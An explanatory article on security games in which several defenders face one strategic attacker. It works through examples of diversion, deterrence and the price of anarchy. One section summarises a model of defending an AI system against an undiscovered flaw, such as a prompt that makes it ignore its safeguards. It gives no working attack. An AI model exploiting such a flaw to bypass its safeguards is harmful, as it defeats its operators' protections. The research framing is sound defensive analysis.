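# Over-investment in defence when a strategic attacker chooses among several defenders

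## What is a security game in which the defenders move first?

A security game is a mathematical model in which defenders pay to protect things they value and an attacker chooses which of those things to strike. Economists and computer scientists use these models to work out where guards, locks or inspections do the most good against an opponent who plans around them. In the version most common in this literature, the defenders act first, and the attacker sees what they have done before choosing a target. This makes it a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, which is any game in which one side commits and the other responds after seeing the commitment.

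Most of this work involves a single defender, such as one airport's police force. When several defenders with separate budgets face the same attacker, strong protection at one target can send him to another defender's target. Defenders who decide separately may then spend more in total than they would if they decided together. Whether they do depends on details that are easy to confuse, so the terms need careful definition.

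### Who moves, and when

A defender is a party that pays to protect one or more targets and bears a loss if an attacker breaches one. For each target, the defender chooses a protection level q, which is the probability that an attack fails. An open door has q = 0, and a door that nobody can get through has q = 1. In a patrol model, q is the chance that a guard is present when the attacker arrives. For a shopkeeper, q reflects the quality of the lock. A higher q costs more money.

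The defenders all set their levels of protection at the same time. The attacker then observes all the levels and strikes one target. A strategic attacker chooses the target that best serves his aims, given what he has seen. In a random attack, by contrast, the choice of target does not depend on how well each one is protected, as when a burglar tosses a coin to choose between two doors.

These games assume that the attacker can observe the defence before he acts. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012), in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, argue that police patrols happen in public, so criminals can eventually estimate the chance of meeting an officer in a given place. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) likewise describes an attacker who watches for many days before choosing a day to attack. He learns only a probability. He may know that dogs patrol a terminal on half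 of all mornings without knowing whether they will patrol this morning. With a fixed rota, he could work that out too, which is why patrol planners randomise. Ordóñez and colleagues compare a fixed commitment to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which one player has to announce her throw.

To solve such a game, one starts from the last move and works out what the attacker would do for every combination of protection levels. One then works out what each defender would choose, knowing how the attacker will respond. Working backwards also rules out empty threats. For example, a burglar might vow to rob whichever shop fits a lock. If the owners believed him, neither would fit one. But once one shop has a lock, he does better robbing the other, so the owners have no reason to believe him.

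### Two shops and one burglar

A bakery and a tailor's shop on the same street have different owners, and each holds $10,000 of stock. One burglar will try one door tonight. He will choose the weaker door, or toss a coin if they are equally strong. A locksmith sells locks of any strength, at a price proportional to the chance of stopping the burglar. A lock that stops him one time in ten costs $600, and one that always stops him costs $6,000.

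With no locks, each owner has an even chance of losing everything, an expected cost of $5,000. If the baker buys the $600 lock, the burglar is certain to rob the tailor instead. Her expected cost falls to $600, while the tailor's doubles to $10,000. The tailor then buys a slightly better lock than hers, which makes her the target again, so she goes back to the locksmith for a better one.

| Bakery's q | Tailor's q | Burglar tries | Bakery's expected cost | Tailor's expected cost |
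|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | either door | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.10 | 0 | tailor's | $600 | $10,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | bakery | $9,600 | $660 |
| 0.12 | 0.11 | tailor's | $720 | $9,560 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | either door | $5,900 | $5,900 |
| 0.91 | 0.90 | tailor's | $5,460 | $6,400 |
| 1 | 1 | either door, in vain | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Until the locks are perfect, each owner gains by buying a slightly better one than the neighbour's, because a few extra dollars remove the owner's whole risk. So both owners keep upgrading until their locks are perfect. By then each has spent $6,000 and neither loses any stock, but both are $1,000 worse off than when they had no locks.

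Both owners choose once, at the same time, and the turn-taking is only a way of finding the game's equilibrium. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) describes the same upward adjustment in a model with any number of defenders, and proves a general over-investment result for it. How the race ends depends on the prices. If a perfect lock had cost more than the stock behind it, an owner would at some point have done better to give up on locks altogether.

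### What counts as too much

Two perfect locks are an *equilibrium among defenders*, meaning that no defender gains by changing its own protection level, given how the attacker will respond. Suppose the baker saves $60 by buying a lock that works 99 times in 100. Her door is now the weaker one, so the burglar is certain to choose it, and a one per cent chance of losing $10,000 costs her $100 on average, which is more than she saved.

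The *joint optimum* is the set of protection levels that minimises the defenders' combined losses and spending, which is what a single owner would choose. A landlord who owned both shops would leave the doors as they are, because two perfect locks cost $12,000 and one burglary costs $10,000. Strengthening only one door would be worse still, because the burglar would rob the other shop and she would pay for both the lock and the burglary.

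*Over-investment* means that equilibrium protection is above the joint optimum, and *under-investment* means that it is below. The two shops over-invest because their equilibrium is full protection, while the joint optimum is no protection.

High spending on defence, even when rivalry has driven it up, can be called over-investment only by comparison with a stated benchmark. If each shop held $15,000 of stock and the locksmith's prices stayed the same, the owners would go through the same race and end up with the same two locks and the same bills. This time, however, the landlord would also have bought those locks, because $12,000 is less than $15,000, so there would be no over-investment.

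The benchmark also depends on whose losses are included. Lou and colleagues add up only the defenders' payoffs, which is the usual choice. In the example with $10,000 of stock, suppose a burglary on the street also costs the shops' customers $3,000 in lost orders. The burglary then does $13,000 of harm, and the two locks that looked wasteful are worth their $12,000.

Researchers measure the waste with the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in equilibrium divided by the total cost at the joint optimum. If a game has several equilibria, they use the one with the highest total cost. With $10,000 of stock per shop, the price of anarchy is 12,000 / 10,000, or 1.2, so separate decisions raise the street's total cost by 20 per cent. With $15,000 of stock per shop, it is exactly 1.

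*Diversion*, the shift of an attack from a better protected target to another one, drives the race. The baker's first lock only diverted the risk of burglary. After paying $600 for the lock, she was $4,400 better off, but it cost the tailor $5,000. The expected loss of stock on the street stayed at $10,000, so the street as a whole was worse off by the price of the lock.

*Spread* is the harm that a breach at one defender causes to the others. If the shops share a cellar, a burglar who gets into the bakery can walk through and rob the tailor too, so the baker's lock protects both shops. The baker has no reason to pay for the tailor's share of the benefit, so she may spend too little on security. Lou and colleagues put diversion and spread into one model because the two push spending in opposite directions.

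*Deterrence* is protection high enough that the attacker attacks nobody, rather than switching to another defender. The burglar in the example above always tries a door, even when he has no hope of opening it, so he is never deterred. If he faced a serious risk of arrest, he might stay at home, and then the baker's lock would not harm the tailor. A *shared target* is one system that several defenders use and whose breach harms all of them, such as a single safe in which both shops keep their takings. An attacker who wants that safe can't switch to a neighbour's, because both shops use the same one.

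### The patrols that made these models known

Single-defender games became widely known through two pieces of scheduling software. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, which the airport's police began using in August 2007 to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside its terminals. According to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, IRIS has been used to schedule US air marshals on commercial flights since 2009. The marshals' problem was far larger, with tens of thousands of flights a day to cover and, by public estimates, a few thousand marshals, compared with eight terminals at the airport.

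These models focus on allocating a fixed number of guards rather than on spending. The defender chooses how often to guard each target. Sinha and colleagues give a small example with two guards and four targets of unequal value. The best plan guards the target the attacker wants most about two thirds of the time, two others half the time and the remaining one a third of the time. The attacker's expected payoff is then zero at all four targets, so he has no reason to prefer any of them.

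The solution therefore lies exactly at a tie, so the model needs a rule for which target the attacker chooses when he is indifferent. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) stresses that such ties are common in security games. Under the usual rule, he attacks whichever of the tied targets the defender would prefer. A reasonable justification is that a lone defender can generally shift her guards slightly to make him strictly prefer that target.

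Lou and colleagues point out that the rule fails with several defenders because it no longer determines *which* defender the attacker favours. If neither shop has locks, the baker assumes that the burglar will choose the tailor, and the tailor assumes that he will choose the bakery. Both conclude that they are safe, and one of them is wrong. Lou and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose at random among tied targets, as the burglar does when he tosses a coin.

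### Does it matter that the attacker moves last?

Moving first can matter a lot in games generally. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) starts with an abstract game in which two players have two options each. If they move simultaneously, one option is better for the row player whatever her opponent does, so she chooses it and gets a payoff of 1 after he plays his best response. If she can commit beforehand to choosing each option with probability one half, his best response changes and she gets 2.5 on average. A single defender who can commit to a randomised plan never does worse by moving first, because she can always commit to what she would have played anyway.

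Some attackers watch for weeks, while others strike without looking or cannot see the undercover officers, so police planners may not know whether to solve a game in which the defender commits first or one in which both sides move at once. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that for a large class of single-defender games the planner needn't choose, because any plan that is optimal when the defender commits first is also an equilibrium plan when both sides move at once. The result holds if the attacker strikes only one target and if a guard who can cover a set of targets together can also be assigned to any subset of them. The airport automatically meets the second condition because each dog team or checkpoint covers one place.

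Air marshals do not naturally meet this condition. A marshal who flies out has to fly back, so he is assigned flights in groups. In principle he could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the bundling matters. One guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together, or targets 3 and 4, which no attacker wants. The defender can tolerate an attack on target 1 but badly wants to avoid one on target 2. If she commits first, she guards the valuable pair only half the time, because guarding it more often would make the attacker prefer target 2. Her guard spends the other half of the time on targets that nobody will attack, just to keep the attack on target 1. If the attacker cannot see her plan, leaving the valuable pair unguarded does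 not influence him, so she guards it all the time and he attacks target 2. When she commits first, this is diversion again, except that one owner is steering the attack among her own targets and bears all the consequences.

To measure how often this happens, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When schedules were bundled and the attacker struck once, the commit-first plan failed to be a simultaneous-move equilibrium plan in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. When the attacker could strike two or three targets at once, failures were common even without bundling. The payoffs were drawn at random rather than estimated from real airports, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

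When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the order of play also makes no difference to payoffs. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves this for a model of network monitoring. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) reports that with several possible types of attacker, the commit-first plan is NP-hard to compute, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the game grows, and that it remains open whether such a method exists for the simultaneous version.

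These results all concern a single defender. With the two shops, the order of moves determines whether the owners buy better locks. If the stock is still worth $10,000 and a perfect lock still costs $6,000, but the locks are hidden inside the doors, the burglar has to choose a shop without knowing how strong they are. An owner can then no longer send him next door by buying a better lock. If he is equally likely to try either shop, a perfect lock saves its owner $5,000 on average and costs $6,000, so neither owner buys one, and the burglar has no reason to prefer either door. The street's total cost is $10,000, the same as for the landlord, who would leave both doors alone whether or not the burglar could see the locks. The total rises to $12,000 only when the shops have separate owners and the locks are visible.

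## How much would one owner of all the targets spend?

The landlord who owned both shops had an easy decision because she knew the burglar valued them equally. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a harder case, in which a single owner doesn't know which target the attacker values most. She sometimes leaves a target undefended on purpose, and sometimes does better with a weak lock than with a strong one, even when the strong one is free. Bier (2005) had already set out the model and its policy implications for the US Department of Homeland Security in a report of the same title. The single owner's choice is the benchmark for judging whether separate owners spend too much.

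### A defender who does not know what the attacker wants

The basic model has two targets, and the attacker strikes exactly one of them. If the attack succeeds, the defender loses d and the attacker gains a, and both amounts can differ between the targets. If it fails, she loses nothing and he gains nothing. He knows all these values, but she knows only her own losses and has a probability distribution over his gains. She may think he probably wants whatever she values most, but she can't rule out other preferences. Bier's example is a terrorist who picks a famous landmark for the publicity, although an attack elsewhere would do more damage.

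Each extra dollar spent on a target raises its protection level q by less than the previous dollar did, and no finite sum brings q to 1. The attacker sees both targets' protection levels and strikes the one where his expected gain, a(1 − q), is larger. The defender either divides a fixed budget between the targets or chooses how much to spend to minimise the sum of her losses and spending.

Since the attacker always strikes somewhere, protection can only move the attack or make it fail. From the defender's point of view, the chance that he attacks each target depends only on the ratio between an attack's chances of success at the two targets. If she halves both chances of success, each target is as likely to be attacked as it was before.

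Suppose the landlord thinks the burglar's chance of trying a door is proportional to his chance of getting through it. (She would conclude this if she treated his gains at the two shops as independent draws from the same exponential distribution.) Each shop holds $10,000 of stock. The tailor's lock stops him 50% of the time, and she cannot improve it. If the bakery's lock stops him 99% of the time, he tries the tailor's door about 98% of the time, and her expected loss is $4,904. If the bakery's lock stops him 80% of the time, he tries the bakery about 29% of the time and usually fails, so her expected loss falls to $4,143. She therefore prefers the weaker lock even if the stronger one is free.

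The landlord deliberately diverts the burglar, but only when that lowers the total loss, because unlike the baker she bears the loss at both doors. Bier shows more generally that any target, however important, can be protected too much given the protection elsewhere.

### Leaving a door open

Suppose a jeweller with $100,000 of stock takes over the tailor's shop and keeps the same lock. With no lock on the bakery, the burglar goes there two times in three, and the landlord's expected loss is $23,333. If she gets a free bakery lock that stops him half the time, he is equally likely to try either shop, and her expected loss rises to $27,500. Under these assumptions, any lock on the bakery increases her expected loss once the jeweller's stock is worth more than eight times the bakery's.

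Bier finds that leaving a target open is more likely to be optimal when the targets differ widely in value and the budget is small. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) gives a formula for a simpler case, in which the defender minimises the larger of the expected losses at two sites. If site 2 is worth A times as much as site 1 and the budget is R, site 1 should get (R − log A)/2, or nothing if that is negative. Each unit of money spent at a site cuts an attack's chance of success there by a factor of about 2.7. With a budget of 1, site 1 gets nothing once site 2 is worth more than 2.7 times as much. With a budget of 2, the cut-off rises to 7.4.

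Bier applies this to the US government's counter-terrorism grants, which at the time guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the total. She objects to the guarantee partly because the money does little good where an attack is unlikely, and partly because it may divert an attack to somewhere it would kill more people. On this view, an occasional small attack could be a sign that the defence is working. The argument depends on the model's assumption that terrorists compare targets in this way.

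If there are many identical targets, the single owner defends none of them. Each of the N targets has a 1/N chance of being attacked, which shrinks as N grows, while the cost of protecting a target stays the same. If one target is clearly more likely to be attacked than the others, she should behave almost as if it were her only target.

*Protecting shared information in networks* (De Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) reaches a different conclusion about open targets. In its model, the members of a network hold copies of one another's documents, and an attacker who breaks into one member's system takes everything stored there. When all members occupy equivalent positions, the joint optimum protects them equally, and the attacker is equally likely to strike any of them.

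They also examine a star, in which each outer member is linked only to one central member. One plan sets protection so that the attacker is equally likely to choose any member. The other leaves one outer member completely unprotected, as a "sacrificial lamb", and protects the rest just enough that the attacker always chooses that member. Let p be the chance that a document passes along a link, and let a protection level of q cost αq²/2, where a higher α makes protection more expensive. A member's payoff is the chance that its own document stays safe, minus what it spends. On a very large star, the average payoff is about 1 − p² + p⁴/(2α) under the first plan and at most about 1 − p² under the second. With p = 0.5 and α = 1, that is 0.78 against 0.75.

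De Witte and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to their use of quadratic costs where earlier models had linear ones. With quadratic costs, the first small amount of protection is almost free, so it seems wasteful to leave any target with none. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bier's model already has diminishing returns to spending. She also finds that, with a fixed budget, a target of low enough value may be left undefended even if the first reduction in its risk is free. The jeweller example shows why, since the free lock did harm only by diverting the attacker.

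The lamb is also a poor choice of sacrifice. All the outer members hold about the same number of documents, so the attacker takes as much from the lamb as from nearly anyone else, whereas Bier's owner gives up something whose loss does her little harm. When members share little, the equalising plan comes close to leaving the outer members open. With p = 0.1 and α = 1, it gives the centre a protection level of about 0.90 and the outer members 0.01. De Witte and colleagues have shown that, in their model, sacrificing a member is a bad idea whenever all members occupy equivalent positions, and that on a very large star sacrificing an outer member does worse than equalising the attack. These results are compatible with the claim by Bier and colleagues, which is only that leaving a target open is sometimes best.

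### Separate owners and secret defences

For two identical targets and no fixed budget, Bier reports that separate owners generally choose more protection than a single owner would, and that the sum of their losses and spending is higher. The attack is less likely to succeed, but the extra safety costs more than it is worth. The exception is when the targets are worth too little for anyone to defend under either arrangement. Bier adds that having one owner on paper may not prevent this overspending, because a federal government whose agencies each look only at their own sector can end up spending like a group of separate owners.

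Bier and colleagues also find that the single owner prefers a public defence to a secret one. Like the patrol planners, she loses nothing by committing to a plan publicly, and she may gain, because a strong lock on the jeweller's door sends the burglar to the bakery only if he knows about it.

Bier gives several reasons for caution here, but had not yet formally analysed all of them. An air marshal cannot be split between flights, so an airline that cannot put one on every flight may do better to hide which flights have them. Secrecy can also help when the attacker doesn't know where the valuables are, because he might infer their location from the locks. Decoys then become useful too, such as the "honey pots" that waste a hacker's time on worthless machines. Some hackers also enjoy breaking into well-defended systems, so visible protection attracts them.

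### When deterrence is worth its price

Bier next lets the attacker choose not to attack. The attacker has an opportunity cost K, the value of whatever he gives up by attacking, and he attacks only if his expected gain at the best target exceeds K. Better protection may therefore divert him to another target or deter him altogether. While K is low, a rise in K makes the owner spend more, because protection is more likely to deter him. Once K is high, he probably won't attack anyway, so she spends less, just as countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

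So an owner who could deter every attack may not want to. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) study this choice for one defender with a single computer system. The attacker decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs him the same amount and has the same chance of success, and he needs only one success. The defender can pay to lower that chance, and if she lowers it far enough, he makes no attempts. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering it that far the *price of deterrence*.

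In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000, the attacker gains the same amount, and each attempt costs him $10,000. He gives up when an attempt has less than about a 9.5 per cent chance of success. (The figure is not exactly 10 because the model allows fractions of an attempt.) If an attempt starts with a 0.5 chance of success, the first $10,000 of spending lowers it to 0.25 and the next $10,000 to 0.125. A system that starts out more vulnerable improves more slowly. Their formulas give these costs:

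| Initial chance that an attempt succeeds | Price of deterrence | Expected loss with no spending | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $23,900 | $85,600 | deter |
| 0.79 | $89,800 | $93,600 | deter |
| 0.80 | $95,400 | $93,800 | spend nothing |

A tiny change in the starting point moves the defender's best choice from spending $89,800 to spending nothing. Here, spending an amount in between is worse than either extreme. If she starts from 0.80 and spends $54,300 to bring the chance of a breach per attempt down to 0.24, the attacker raises his effort from 1.7 attempts to 3.7. The overall chance of a breach falls only from 94 per cent to 63 per cent. Her spending and expected loss then total $117,500, more than if she had done nothing.

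The jump depends on how spending reduces vulnerability. For another type of cost curve, Ebel and Mitra find that a moderate amount of protection can be best. They also compare their results with an influential earlier model by Gordon and Loeb, in which the attacker doesn't respond to the defence. For the cost curves Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, whereas Ebel and Mitra's defender, at a starting chance of 0.79, spends nearly as much as the loss she would otherwise expect.

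### Finding and repairing flaws in an AI system

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask the same question about an AI system with an undiscovered vulnerability, such as a prompt that makes it ignore its safeguards. The defender can pay for discovery, meaning automated tests and human testers who look for the flaw before an attacker exploits it. She can also pay for faster repair after a break-in. The attacker sees both investments and then decides how hard to search.

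| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | rate at which the defender finds and fixes the flaw before a break-in | starts at 1 |
| μ | rate at which she repairs the system after a break-in | starts at 1 |
| a | attacker's search effort | he chooses it |
| r | attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort | 1 |
| v | attacker's gain per unit of time inside the system | 4 |
| c | attacker's cost per unit of effort | 1 |
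| L | defender's loss per unit of time that he is inside | 8 |
| θ | vr/c, the strength of the attacker's incentive | 4 |
| κ | defender's cost of raising m by 1 | 1.5 |
| η | defender's cost of raising μ by 1 | 2 |

The two sides are in a race to find the flaw. The attacker wins it with probability ra/(ra + m), and then stays inside for an average time of 1/μ. His expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

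He increases his effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains him, which happens when ra + m = √(θm/μ). Putting this into the probability of winning gives 1 − √(mμ/θ). A break-in costs the defender L/μ on average, so her expected loss while the attacker is active is

(L/μ)(1 − √(mμ/θ)).

If mμ is at least θ, even the first unit of effort isn't worthwhile for the attacker, so he doesn't search and the defender's loss is zero. Deterrence depends on the product of the two rates, so a defender who repairs twice as fast can deter him with half the discovery rate.

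In the example, m and μ both start at 1. The attacker then breaks in half the time, and the expected loss is 8 × (1 − √(1/4)) = 4. The paper's formulas give the defender's best investment and the cheapest way to deter him:

| Choice | m | μ | Spending | Chance of break-in | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new investment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1/3 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
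| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0 | 0 | 3.43 |

Deterrence is better than doing nothing, but accepting a one in three chance of a break-in is better still. Full deterrence would then cost the defender another 2.03 and prevent a loss of only 1.63. If discovery and repair cost more (κ = 2 and η = 6), the cheapest deterrence costs 5.86, more than the entire loss of 4, and her best choice is to buy nothing. With the other values unchanged, she should pay for deterrence only if κ is at most 1 or η is at most 0.25.

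In this model, as discovery becomes cheaper, the owner gradually buys more of it until the attacker gives up, without the sudden jump that Ebel and Mitra found. The results differ because the two models assume different relationships between spending and safety, so anyone who wanted to know whether a real defender faces a jump would have to measure that relationship. Majumdar and Chavan say their numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on attacks.

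Splitting discovery from repair also shows that a defender can reduce harm without making break-ins less likely. In one comparison, with cheaper attacks and different defence costs, the chance of a break-in is 0.58 whether or not the defender can invest in repair, but the expected time the attacker spends inside falls from 0.58 to 0.25 when she can.

Majumdar and Chavan's attacker has only one system to attack, so the attack ends when he gives up. Bier notes that an attacker's opportunity cost may include the value of attacking another defender. If it does, spending that deters him from one company's system may divert him to another's, and the company that paid for it has no reason to consider the damage there.

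## Why do separate defenders spend too much?

Defenders can waste a lot when each ignores the attacks it diverts to others. Lou and colleagues calculate how much, and their simplest model extends the two-shop example to any number of owners.

The idea that protection diverts attacks is older than these models. Lee (2013), in *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, points to the economist Todd Sandler's work on terrorism. By 1988 economists had modelled a terrorist group that decides whether to attack and which of two targets to strike, while each target pays for its own protection. They found that targets tend to deter too much when terrorism is domestic, but can deter too much or too little when it crosses borders. They also found that better information about the terrorists' preferences can increase the waste if the targets don't coordinate, and that with perfect information there may be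 no equilibrium.

### Five defenders and one attack

Suppose n defenders each have one target. A successful attack costs the target's owner v and nobody else anything. Complete protection costs c, so a protection level of q costs qc. The attacker strikes the target with the lowest q, choosing at random if several tie. For the two shops, n was 2, v was $10,000 and c was $6,000.

In equilibrium, all the defenders must choose the same level of protection, q. If one target were better protected than the weakest, the attacker would never strike it, and its owner could save money by lowering q slightly.

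Suppose they all choose the same q, somewhere below 1. The attacker picks each target with probability 1/n, so each defender's expected cost is

qc + (1 − q)v/n.

If one defender raises its level by a small amount δ, the attacker is certain to go elsewhere, and that defender pays only (q + δ)c. It saves

(1 − q)v/n − δc.

The first term is the loss the defender avoids by upgrading, which is positive whenever q is below 1. The second is the price of the upgrade, and the defender can make δ as small as it likes. A small enough upgrade is therefore always worth buying, so no common level below 1 is an equilibrium.

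That leaves full protection, where each defender pays c and loses nothing. A defender that cuts back to a lower q becomes the weakest target, so the attacker will certainly strike it. Its expected cost is then qc + (1 − q)v, which equals c + (1 − q)(v − c). If v is at least c, cutting back does not lower this cost, so full protection is the only equilibrium. If v is less than c, cutting back does lower it, and the game has no equilibrium.

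A single owner of all n targets would also protect them equally, since extra protection on one target would only move the attack. She pays for n targets but faces only one attack, so her expected cost is

nqc + (1 − q)v = v + q(nc − v).

This rises or falls steadily with q, so her best choice is to protect everything fully if v is at least nc and to protect nothing otherwise.

A separate defender that leaves its target unprotected is certain to be attacked, so it weighs the whole loss, v, against the cost of protecting one target, c. It therefore protects fully once v reaches c. A single owner has to protect all n targets to prevent the same loss, so it protects fully only once v reaches nc. When v is at least c but less than nc, the separate defenders over-invest.

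When there are five defenders with v = 3 and c = 1, they all buy full protection. Together they spend 5 to avoid a single loss of 3, so the price of anarchy is 5/3. Each defender's expected cost is 1, compared with 0.6 if nobody had bought protection. A single owner would buy full protection only if the loss were at least 5.

More generally, the price of anarchy in this range is nc/v. It grows in proportion to the number of defenders, because each new one adds c to total spending while the attacker still strikes only once. If full protection costs a fifth of the loss, the price of anarchy is 1 with five defenders, meaning they waste nothing, and 2 with ten.

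### When full protection costs more than the loss

Now suppose the five defenders have v = 1 and c = 2. None would pay 2 to protect something worth 1, but each will pay something to be safer than the others. Each keeps raising its protection above the others' until q reaches 0.5, where protection costs as much as the loss it prevents. Beyond that point, a defender does better to drop all its protection and accept the attack. The others then need only a little protection to be safer than that defender, so they cut back too, before starting to raise their protection again.

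Lou and colleagues therefore look for an approximate equilibrium, a set of protection levels at which no defender can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own level. ε is smallest when every defender chooses q = v/c, which is 0.5 here. Each then pays 1 for protection and expects to lose another 0.1. A defender could cut its expected cost from 1.1 to 1 by raising its level slightly or dropping it to zero, so ε is 0.1. The defenders' costs total 5.5, whereas a single owner would buy no protection and lose 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 5.5, or n + 1 − v/c in general.

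Lou and colleagues use this as their prediction of what the defenders will do. The prediction is weak because each defender still has two ways to cut its costs by about 9 per cent, and nothing in the model explains why it would use neither.

Lee offers a firmer answer for a similar game, in which perfect protection again costs more than the loss. The game has no equilibrium in which each target settles on a definite protection level, but it has one in which each target draws its level at random, so the others never know what level they have to beat. Lou and colleagues say an equilibrium may not exist even if defenders randomise, but in their model q already includes the randomness, so the attacker knows, for example, that a guard is present half the time. In Lee's model, each target draws the protection level itself at random, and the attacker sees the level drawn.

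The same reasoning applies to the five defenders with v = 1 and c = 2. In equilibrium, each draws a q between 0 and 0.5, and the chance that the draw is higher than any given q is the fourth root of (1 − 2q)/(1 − q). A defender's expected cost is 1 at every level it might draw. At q = 0 it spends nothing but is certain to be attacked, and at q = 0.5 it is not attacked but has spent 1. The average level is about 0.43 and the total cost is 5. The price of anarchy is therefore 5 instead of 5.5, so by either method the defenders' total cost is at least five times what a single owner's would be.

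In Lee's own model, each further reduction in risk costs more than the previous one, and the terrorist decides whether to start an operation by comparing his costs with the damage he expects to do. Separate targets still spend more than coordinated ones, and the extra spending makes an attack less likely. Over-investment therefore doesn't depend on protection having a constant price, or on an attacker who always strikes.

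The comparison depends on timing, however. Lee's targets invest without knowing whether the terrorist has already started an operation. If coordinated targets could commit to their protection before he decided whether to start, they would buy more, because it might deter him. Separate targets could be spending too much or too little compared with that higher benchmark.

### Owners with several targets

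Lou and colleagues next give each defender k targets, while the attacker still strikes only one. A defender who removes all its protection saves kc but loses v, so full protection is an equilibrium only if v is at least kc. A single defender who owned all the targets would fully protect them only if v were at least nkc. When v is between kc and nkc, the price of anarchy is nkc/v.

If v is less than kc, there is again no equilibrium. The best approximate one sets every target's protection at v/(kc), and the price of anarchy is n + 1 − v/(kc). With five defenders, v = 3 and c = 1, the formulas give:

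| Targets per defender | Protection level | Total spending | Expected loss | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 15 | 2.10 | 5.70 |

In every row, a single owner would buy no protection and lose 3. The separate defenders' total spending stops rising at 15, because none of them will spend more than the 3 it stands to lose. When they have more than three targets each, they spend the same total but less on each one. As the number of targets grows, the price of anarchy approaches 6, because the defenders still spend 15 in total and the attack almost always succeeds.

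Merging owners doesn't always reduce overspending. Suppose there are twelve targets, again with v = 3 and c = 1. Twelve separate owners spend 12 to avoid a loss of 3, so the price of anarchy is 4. Four owners with three targets each spend the same amount, because each still finds full protection worth buying. With two owners of six targets each, the protection level falls to 0.5 and the price of anarchy to 2.5.

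### A bounded ratio and a growing bill

In Lou and colleagues' general model, a target's owner can lose something even when nobody attacks the target or an attack fails. Let b be the owner's loss when the attacker leaves the target alone, f the loss when an attack fails and s the loss when an attack succeeds, where b is the smallest and s the largest. The earlier models are the special case in which b and f are zero and s is v.

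Full protection is now an equilibrium if

s − f ≥ kc − (n − 1)(f − b)/n.

The last term makes full protection easier to sustain. When everyone is fully protected, the attacker strikes each defender with probability 1/n. If one defender cuts back, the attacker is certain to strike it, and with this term even a failed attack does harm. In one of Lou and colleagues' examples, b = 1, f = 2, s = 10 and c = 1. With five defenders, full protection is then an equilibrium as long as each has at most eight targets.

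If the condition fails, the best approximate equilibrium has a protection level of (s − b)/(kc). The formula should be capped at 1 because the level is a probability, and with nine targets each and c = 0.99, it gives the five defenders a level of 1.01.

A single owner buys full protection if s − f is at least nkc. Otherwise she buys none, and pays s for the target that the attacker strikes and b for each of the other nk − 1. Lou and colleagues' theorem has n − 1 instead of nk − 1. The same error appears in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, a shorter version by Lou and Vorobeychik. It must be a misprint, because there are nk targets and the price-of-anarchy formulas that follow use nk − 1. With five defenders and two targets each, the joint optimum costs 19, whereas the printed formula would give 14. The equilibrium costs 21, so the price of anarchy is about 1.11, not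 1.5.

With the correct figure, the price of anarchy when an equilibrium exists and a single owner would buy nothing is

1 + (nkc − (s − f))/(s + (nk − 1)b).

As the number of defenders grows, this ratio approaches 1 + c/b, which is 2 in the example, whereas in the earlier models it grew without limit. Lou and colleagues find the contrast surprising and important, since the ratio is unbounded only if b is exactly zero.

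The difference matters less than it seems to. The owners pay b for every target whatever anyone decides. If b, f and s all rise by the same amount, every defender makes the same choices and the group wastes the same amount of money, but both totals are larger, so the ratio moves closer to 1. For example, if the baker and the tailor each also pay $10,000 in rent, their price of anarchy falls from 1.2 to about 1.07, but they still waste $2,000.

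In the five-defender example, increasing the number of targets per defender from 20 to 100 lowers the price of anarchy from 1.38 to 1.09 but raises the extra cost of deciding separately from 41.4 to 44.3. The defenders therefore need to know the extra cost, rather than the price of anarchy, to judge whether coordination is worthwhile.

### Which target does the attacker choose in a tie?

All these results assume that the attacker chooses at random among equally weak targets. The usual rule, that he breaks ties in the defender's favour, failed for the two shops, and with five owners it can make protection seem unnecessary.

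Suppose v = 6 and c = 1. A single owner would protect all five targets, since that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 6. Suppose instead that the targets have five separate owners, none has protection, and each assumes that the attacker will choose someone else when targets are equally attractive. Each owner expects to lose nothing, so none buys protection, and one of them loses 6. Under this assumption, the unprotected state counts as an equilibrium. So does every other level of protection that all five share, because raising it appears to bring an owner no benefit and lowering it attracts the attack. If the attacker breaks ties at random, full protection is the only equilibrium.

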